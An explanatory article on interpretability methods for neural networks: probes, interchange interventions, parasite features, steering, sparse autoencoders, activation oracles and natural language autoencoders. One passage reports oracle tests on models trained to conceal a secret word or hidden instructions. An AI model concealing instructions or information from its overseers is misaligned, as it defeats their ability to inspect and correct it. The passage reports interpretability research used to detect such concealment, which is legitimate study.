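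Testing a probe on random labels shows whether it can memorise, but not whether it computes the feature itself by a simple rule. A small probe could work out a disc's colour by combining whether the disc is "mine or yours" with whose turn it is, yet be unable to memorise random labels. It would count as highly selective even though the network had never combined the two.

### Interchange interventions

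Causal abstraction tests whether a network behaves like a proposed algorithm when a researcher changes an intermediate step in both. The test has four steps:

1. Choose an algorithm and one of its intermediate variables.
2. Choose an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activation vector into new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to the variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. Replace the base's values of the assigned coordinates with the source's, convert the result back into an activation vector, and run the remaining layers. This is an interchange intervention.
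4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and check whether the two answers agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of base and source pairs for which they agree.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that we can use as a small example. The input has two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair, then compares the results. Let u be 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and let v be the same for the second pair. Suppose a network's hidden layer has two neurons, h₁ = u + v and h₂ = u − v, and the network answers "yes" when h₁ is further from zero than h₂.

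| Run | u | v | h₁ | h₂ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: circle, circle; star, moon | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Source: circle, square; star, star | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | No |
| Base with u from the source | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | Yes |

After the swap, neither pair matches in the algorithm, so it also answers "yes". The alignment map here is the linear function u = (h₁ + h₂)/2, v = (h₁ − h₂)/2. If we instead treat h₁ as the variable u and copy only that neuron, nothing changes, because h₁ is 0 in both runs. Copying h₁ agrees with the algorithm in 8 of the 16 combinations of base and source, while using the alignment map agrees in all 16.

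Researchers train the alignment map by gradient descent to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's, then measure accuracy on new pairs. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network in which no grouping of neurons matched this algorithm but a rotation of the hidden layer did. They hold that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on the chosen class of maps. As of August 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable nonlinearly.

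### Fitting any algorithm to any network

If researchers allow every reversible map, the test loses its meaning. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some map then gives perfect agreement between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer.
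- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because we can choose what happens after a swap. Combining one coordinate from the source with the rest from the base can give a combination that no ordinary input produces. We can define the map to send that combination to any unused activation vector, including one that makes the network give the required answer. Such a vector is always available, because there are only countably many combinations to place but uncountably many vectors for each answer. The last assumption matters when the base and source are the same input, because the swap then changes nothing and the network's ordinary answer must already be right.

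Geiger and colleagues recall arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that simple theories of computation become trivial if they place few limits on how physical states correspond to computational ones. Similarly, perfect agreement through an unrestricted map would not be evidence of nonlinear compression.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such a map, since the theorem only proves that one exists. They used reversible neural networks as the nonlinear maps. The task was to compare two pairs of items, where each item was a list of four numbers. On a small network with random weights, these maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. In the trained network, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at the first, which suggested that the variables were easier to find at the first layer. This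 difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Nonlinear maps fitted the algorithm to the models with 100% accuracy, even when the models had random weights. The maps also fitted it to the trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task, though less accurately than to the versions with random weights.

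For the 410M model, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test throughout training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | Interchange intervention accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy and approaches 100% only at the end |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Reaches 100% as training advances |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Near 100% for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
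| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Near 100% throughout, including with random weights |

The linear map seems more informative because its success depends on what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this view but write that they "cannot make this intuition formal". They add that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so a linear map may also learn part of the task.

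Sutter and colleagues also compared the maps on networks whose algorithm is known. They trained one network to compute a logical formula as (A and B) or (B and C), and another to compute the same formula as B and (A or C). At the layer trained to hold the intermediate values, a linear map gave essentially perfect accuracy for the algorithm that network was trained on and about 75% or 65% for the other, depending on the network. Nonlinear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy for both algorithms.

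This is good evidence that linear maps can rule out a wrong explanation that flexible maps allow. But training had forced the intermediate values into particular neurons, which made their representation linear, so the experiment can't show how well a linear map would do on a network that had packed those values together.

### Other limits on the map

Restricting the map to linear functions would miss any code that isn't linear, so researchers have looked for other restrictions, such as requiring the map to work on inputs unlike those in training. In the main language-model experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, even complex maps failed on the random 410M model, apparently because they had relied on particular names. On the trained model, a nonlinear map still scored 100% and a linear one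 scored reasonably high.

That result partly resolves the dilemma, because the nonlinear map now distinguishes a trained model from a random one. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that questions about implementation are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. But how demanding a held-out test is depends on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. The shape-comparison experiment used random numbers as inputs, so its test inputs were also new, yet the random network still exceeded 80%.

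Another possible limit is on the map's complexity. The 8-layer map can fit a random model, so researchers could find the smallest map that still works and compare its size between trained and random networks. They could also fix the form of the code in advance, as in the onion edit for recurrent networks, and learn only a few quantities such as scales or segment boundaries. But there is no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled the same question for probes.

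#### Parasite features

Linear maps can also give false results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a map can join a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a direction that changes the output, even if the network never connects them.

For example, suppose a layer stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the number of the verb as n, which is −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". Gender has no effect on the verb. We can describe the same layer with new coordinates, a = g and b = n − g. "The man" gives a = −1 and b = 0, while "the woman" gives a = 1 and b = −2. Putting the woman's a into the run on "the man" gives a = 1 and b = 0, which converts back to g = 1 and n = 1. The network then continues "the man" with "are", as if gender controlled the verb.

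Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this effect in Pythia-1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation: it rotates the activation vector, then applies a further linear function to just two coordinates. The same kind of map seemed to find the "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing this variable to "no carry" should turn the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81, and it did. But removing the two coordinates reduced addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't rely on these coordinates, because other parts of the model may have compensated.

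They also moved activation vectors to many points in the two-dimensional space that the map had found. In both false cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. In the real case, subject-verb agreement in number, the two directions could line up. This check would be useful for nonlinear maps too, because it shows whether inputs already lie in the region that produces their usual output.

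A limit on how far a map can stretch vectors would exclude the gender example. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. Applying this limit to both a reversible map and its inverse would leave only rotations and reflections. However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, rotations can also find parasite features.

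Requiring natural activations would mean that, after a swap, the edited vector must resemble vectors that the network produces on real inputs. This would remove some of the freedom that the proof for unlimited maps relies on, but it wouldn't rule out every parasite feature. A model often represents plural verbs, so the edited vector in the gender example could look normal even though "the man" would never produce it.

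Agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions also doesn't establish where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. Someone looking for two features packed into one direction needs to know that location.

### Steering as evidence for linearity

In steering, the researcher adds the same vector on every input, so the intervention itself doesn't use a trained alignment map. If the vector reliably produces the expected change across many contexts, as the Othello edits did, a linear code is a natural explanation, because the vector's effect on a nonlinear code would usually vary with the context. Successful steering is therefore better evidence for linearity than a successful linear probe.

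But average effects can hide this variation. Suppose a direction carries t from the Z = 3 code, and a researcher adds 0.1 to t on inputs from the lower two segments. For 70% of these inputs, the decoded y rises by 0.3 and x stays the same. The other 30% cross into the next segment, so y falls by 0.7 and x rises by one third. On average, y doesn't change and x rises by 0.1, as if t were a linear direction for x alone.

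The choice of strength can also mislead, because adding exactly one third to t on those inputs always raises x by one segment and never changes y. A stronger test of linearity would use several strengths and record the effect on other features for each input. For t = 0.4, adding 0.1 raises y from 0.2 to 0.5, while for t = 0.6 it lowers y from 0.8 to 0.1. A linear code wouldn't reverse the effect this way, but nonlinear later layers could, so a reversal would justify further investigation without proving that the code is nonlinear.

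Steering also tests only what a direction does to the output, not whether the network normally stores the feature there. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) cites findings that some steering vectors change behaviour even though the corresponding feature can't be decoded along them, and that steering experiments can't determine a unique vector without a stated reference. Sutter, Yao and colleagues speculate that a probe for one feature could by chance find a direction that steers an unrelated output, and that an SAE could merge the two directions into one apparent feature.

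The successes of linear methods are also a selected sample. Geiger and colleagues list linear findings in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and several other areas, and note that the researchers behind them all assumed linear maps could find the variables. These findings support the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. But Smith's objection to the strong form applies to steering too, because researchers can steer only along directions they have already found.

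## Reading a nonlinear code as a circuit or decoding it automatically

A trained probe or alignment map can compute things that the network never does. But a network that packs two features into one number usually has to unpack them before using them separately, so its own weights should contain a decoder. In their appendix, Elhage and colleagues suggest reading the code from those weights. Researchers can treat the packed number's direction as a linear feature and reverse engineer the packing and unpacking like any other circuit. Elhage and colleagues conclude that nonlinear compression "shouldn't pose a fundamental challenge to interpretability", with one exception.

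### The two-into-one code as a circuit

The nine-neuron design from earlier packs x and y into t with Z = 3, and four neurons in a later block unpack them. Suppose an analyst finds these four neurons without knowing what they do. All of them take their input from the direction that carries t. Each outputs zero until t passes a threshold, and above that its output grows by the same amount as t. If the steps of the staircase are ramps of width 0.02, the weights look like this:

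| Neuron | Threshold on t | Output weight to a free direction | Output weight to the packed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.323 | +16.7 | −50 |
| 2 | 0.343 | −16.7 | +50 |
| 3 | 0.657 | +16.7 | −50 |
| 4 | 0.677 | −16.7 | +50 |

We can't learn much from any single neuron, but neurons 1 and 2 have nearly the same threshold and opposite output weights, so together they form one of the two-ReLU steps described earlier. Neurons 3 and 4 form another, so we can tell from the weights alone that something changes abruptly near t = 1/3 and t = 2/3.

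The analyst can then run different values of t through the block and tabulate the results. In this design, the packed direction holds 3t before the block, and the block also adds a constant 1/6 to the free direction.

| t | Free direction after the block | Packed direction after the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
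| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

Except on the narrow ramps, the free direction takes one of three values, the coarse values of x. The packed direction rises from 0 to 1 three times as t increases, and its value is y. The analyst has recovered both numbers without training a probe or guessing the formula.

The table doesn't show what x and y mean, but the analyst can find out by sorting texts by each output separately, as with any linear feature. If x measured how formal a text is and y how positive it is, texts with the same value on the free direction would be similarly formal, regardless of how positive they were. The analyst can also check the earlier block that packs x and y together. Before that block, x and y each have their own direction, and the block's neurons should have thresholds at x = 1/3 and x = 2/3.

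This account also predicts what should happen if the analyst deletes neurons 3 and 4. Nothing should change while t is below 0.657. At t = 0.9, the decoded x should fall from 0.83 to 0.5, and the decoded y should rise from 0.7 to 1.7, which is outside its normal range. A wrong account would be unlikely to predict all of this correctly.

### Shared neurons and several layers

In a real network, a neuron usually takes input from many features. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 also respond to another feature z, with a weight of 0.2. When z is 1, the step moves from about t = 0.33 to about t = 0.13, so the analyst has to tabulate combinations of t and z. With six such features at ten levels each, the table would have a million rows.

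Elhage and colleagues point out that without superposition, researchers could identify one direction, remove it from the activations, and look for the next feature in what remains. Features in superposition overlap, so removing one direction also removes part of the others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim worked out most of a network with shared neurons, but it had only 50 neurons, a known task and a linear code.

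A network may also spread the unpacking over several layers. If neurons 1 and 2 are in one block and neurons 3 and 4 are in another several blocks later, the packed direction between the two blocks holds y for the lower two segments and y + 1 for the top one. An analyst who examined only the first block would misread the direction.

Most transformers also rescale the activation vector according to its length before each block. If the vector is 10% longer than usual, a t of 0.35 reaches the neurons as 0.32 and falls in the wrong segment. The network would then decode the wrong values unless it left gaps between segments or corrected for the length, and either remedy would give the analyst more to work out.

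### Computing without unpacking

The exception is a network that does complex computation on features while they stay packed, which Elhage and colleagues thought unlikely. Such a network would not need to give x or y its own direction, so the analyst would have no unpacking circuit to find.

In a small version of this, the range of t is divided into six intervals, one for each combination of the three coarse values of x with y above or below 0.5. A yes-or-no question about these combinations has one answer per interval, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible questions. A single threshold on t is enough for 12 of them, including the two whose answer is the same in every interval. The other 52 need at most five steps, or ten neurons. A network could therefore compute the answer to any of the 64 questions directly from t.

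The analyst can tabulate the answers for a single packed number, but a computation that combines ten has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations of intervals. If the network then packs its results into new numbers for the next layer, the analyst has to start again there and never reaches a layer where each feature has its own direction.

Computing without unpacking is less of a problem in a linear code. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that computes absolute values while its features are in superposition. Adler and Shavit constructed one that computes logical ANDs without error, entirely in superposition, in a fixed number of layers. The construction groups the ANDs by how many of them each input feature takes part in, and handles each group with one of three techniques. Copies of the network can be chained, with each taking the previous one's results as inputs. These results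 are also in a linear code, so a researcher can check them at each stage without understanding the neurons in between, which is simpler than a nonlinear code would allow.

### Iterative decoders for linear codes

If nonlinear compression were common throughout a network, working out each circuit by hand would take too long. Elhage and colleagues suggest that automated decoding might then be worthwhile, but they don't propose a method. The automatic decoders closest to standard SAEs still assume a linear code, though they can handle denser superposition than a single round of dot products can.

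Suppose three features have directions 120° apart in a plane, and feature 1 is active at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 0.5. The activation vector is (0.75, 0.43). Its dot products with the three directions are 0.75, 0 and −0.75, so a ReLU readout would miss feature 2 completely.

Matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing, finds it by repeating three steps:

1. Take the dot product of each direction with the part of the vector not yet explained, which at first is the whole vector.
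2. Select the feature with the largest dot product, and add that amount to its estimate.
3. Subtract the same amount of its direction from the unexplained part.

| Round | Feature selected | Estimates for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75, 0.38, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.94, 0.38, 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.94, 0.47, 0 |

The algorithm can detect feature 2 once it subtracts feature 1, which had been masking it. Further rounds bring the estimates closer to 1 and 0.5. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds this algorithm into an SAE called MP-SAE, which learns its directions by training through the repeated steps.

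MP-SAE needs at least one round for each active feature, so it takes longer when more features are active. Vompa proposes an alternative, IHT-SAE, named after the iterative hard thresholding algorithm. It begins with the estimates of an ordinary SAE that keeps only the k strongest features. Each round then works like the iterative shrinkage described earlier, except that it keeps the k largest estimates instead of shrinking them all, and IHT-SAE learns the size of each adjustment. In the three-feature example, with k = 2 and full-sized adjustments, it passes through the same estimates as matching pursuit. With many features, one round can correct dozens of estimates.

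Vompa compared the methods on the language model Qwen3-4B and on CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Each method could use 32 active features per input. The table shows how much variance each method explained in CLIP, and how much each model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the real activations.

| Method | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, rise in loss | Qwen3-4B, rise in loss |
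|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, one step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 rounds | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Both iterative methods helped on CLIP. On Qwen3-4B, MP-SAE more than halved the damage, but 16 rounds of IHT-SAE, which need about the same amount of computation, increased it. All the methods explained about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen3-4B, so that measure couldn't distinguish them.

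Vompa's explanation is that a few features in language models are far stronger than the rest, and matching pursuit removes them before they can distort the weaker ones. If so, MP-SAE's advantage may come mostly from handling these extreme values, and it would be weak evidence about whether the model stores its other features too densely for dot products to read. The scores also measure only reconstruction, so they don't show that the learned directions match features the model uses.

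### When features occur in new combinations

A decoder can learn the wrong directions and still accurately reconstruct data that resembles its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on artificial data in which some features never occurred together, then evaluating them on the missing combinations.

For example, with three features, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. The decoder has to tell whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. It can do well in training by tracking signs of feature 2, which always accompanies feature 1 there. This shortcut fails when feature 1 appears with feature 3 instead.

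The data were a linear code with more features than dimensions and known feature directions. Given those directions, a fast form of the iterative shrinkage algorithm described earlier reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations of features, with 50 to 10,000 features. When the algorithm also had to learn the directions, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it fell behind the probe as the number of features grew. None of the four kinds of SAE, including MP-SAE, consistently outperformed a linear probe on the raw activations.

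Vompa suggests that standard SAEs fail on new combinations because their encoders take only one step. But when Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's directions and replaced its encoder with the iterative algorithm, performance barely improved. Many of the learned directions were far from the true ones, which a better encoder can't fix. The two explanations are partly compatible, because an SAE learns its encoder and directions together. A weak encoder could lead it to learn bad directions during training, and replacing the encoder afterwards wouldn't correct them.

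More training data helped the iterative method but not the SAEs. With 100 features, ten of them active, and 47 dimensions, the average correlation between the iterative method's estimates and the true feature values rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples. But with 5,000 features, its directions were also mostly wrong, and their average cosine similarity to the true directions was about 0.25.

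On real activations, the differences were much smaller. Across eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for the iterative method, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a standard SAE. These tasks used ordinary text without held-out combinations of concepts, so the large failures have been shown only on artificial data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark yet tests new combinations of known concepts in natural text.

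These difficulties arose even though the code was linear and only the directions were unknown. For a nonlinear code, a decoder would also have to find the formula, which the iterative SAEs can't do. On the Z = 3 code, they would most likely learn t as one feature, as a standard SAE would.

### Oracles that answer questions about activations

Another approach is to train a language model to take activations as input and describe them in words. Because this decoder has many nonlinear layers, it could in principle learn to unpack a nonlinear code without researchers having to specify the code's form.

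In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models for this task on a wider range of data. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a review is positive. After an early layer, the researchers rescale each activation vector they want to examine and add it to the oracle's own vector at one of the placeholders.

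The oracle learns to produce known answers, from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions, such as what tone a chatbot has been told to use;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true;
- requests for up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the ones whose activations it receives.

The last kind needs no human labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like. Including it improved most results even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

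Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that they or others had trained to hide something. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another, a model follows hidden instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

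On some tasks, an oracle could succeed by reconstructing the input text and reasoning from it. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes of 100 fictional people, such as their favourite food, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracle had never seen these facts, so it could do better than guessing only by using the activations. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

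The oracle may be a better decoder than its low accuracy here suggests, because the open models' activations may not have encoded the facts in a stable form. The models could state the facts over 80% of the time when asked open-ended questions, but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. In a similar earlier test, linear probes reached only 25%.

These results show that oracles can extract information that isn't in the text, but they don't show how the model stored that information. If an oracle decoded y correctly from a packed number, researchers would still have to find the thresholds near 1/3 and 2/3 to know that the code was nonlinear.

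### Natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation vector into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed vector is close to the original.

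The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activations come from. The verbaliser produced nonsense without initial training, so the researchers first trained both models on Claude's summaries of the preceding text. After this step, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser generates several descriptions and learns to favour those that lead to better reconstructions. A penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour helps keep the text readable. The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

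This objective barely rewards the verbaliser for reporting a packed feature. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that, because all the vectors have length 1, the error depends only on the angle between the original and the reconstruction. In the Z = 3 code, y accounts for one ninth of the variance of t. If t accounts for a fiftieth of the whole vector's variance, a description that left out y would lose only about 0.2% of the total variance. A system that already misses 20% to 40% of that variance could ignore y with little effect on its score.

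A good reconstruction also doesn't mean that the description explains anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the description has the same role as the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder. It only has to carry enough information to identify the vector, which it could do by quoting the input.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this in a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens explained 64% of the variance, while the full system explained about 80%. The paper doesn't describe this as a major problem at present, because the 12-position version did about as well as the standard one on most other tests,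 and better on one. Still, quotation alone could produce much of the reconstruction score.

### Detecting invented answers

Both kinds of decoder can produce false statements. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often give incorrect answers, and that they answer even with little basis because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions could get the general theme right but include false details. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, a description might wrongly state that the text mentions a particular king.

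Researchers can catch an error like this by checking the text. They can't do this for claims about what a model is planning or suspects, which are often the most useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead look for such claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, since these are more likely to be true.

Researchers can ask an oracle the same question several times and keep only the answers that agree often enough. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites work in which this reduced invented answers. However, repetition won't expose an error that the oracle makes every time. Some answers are also too vague to check, including about half of the free-text answers on safety tasks in another study that the paper cites.

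If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the concept may still be present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

Independent evidence is more convincing than agreement between answers. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, the descriptions suggested that the model treated the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, with prompts translated into English but replies left in other languages.

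Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a description by changing it. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions into vectors, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. When the multiple was large enough, the new rhyme appeared about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model uses. But the edit adds a fixed vector, so it has the same limits as other steering experiments for testing how the model stores the plan.

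Researchers could test whether verbal decoders can handle nonlinear compression by planting a known code in a model. They could take two features that the model stores linearly, pack them into one direction with Z = 3, add neurons that unpack them later, and train an oracle or a natural language autoencoder on the altered activations. An oracle that could report x but not y would have learned no more than a linear probe might. One that recovered both could help find candidate codes in ordinary models. If its answers about one feature alternated as a researcher steadily increased the activation along a single direction, that direction would be a good place to look for neurons with paired thresholds.
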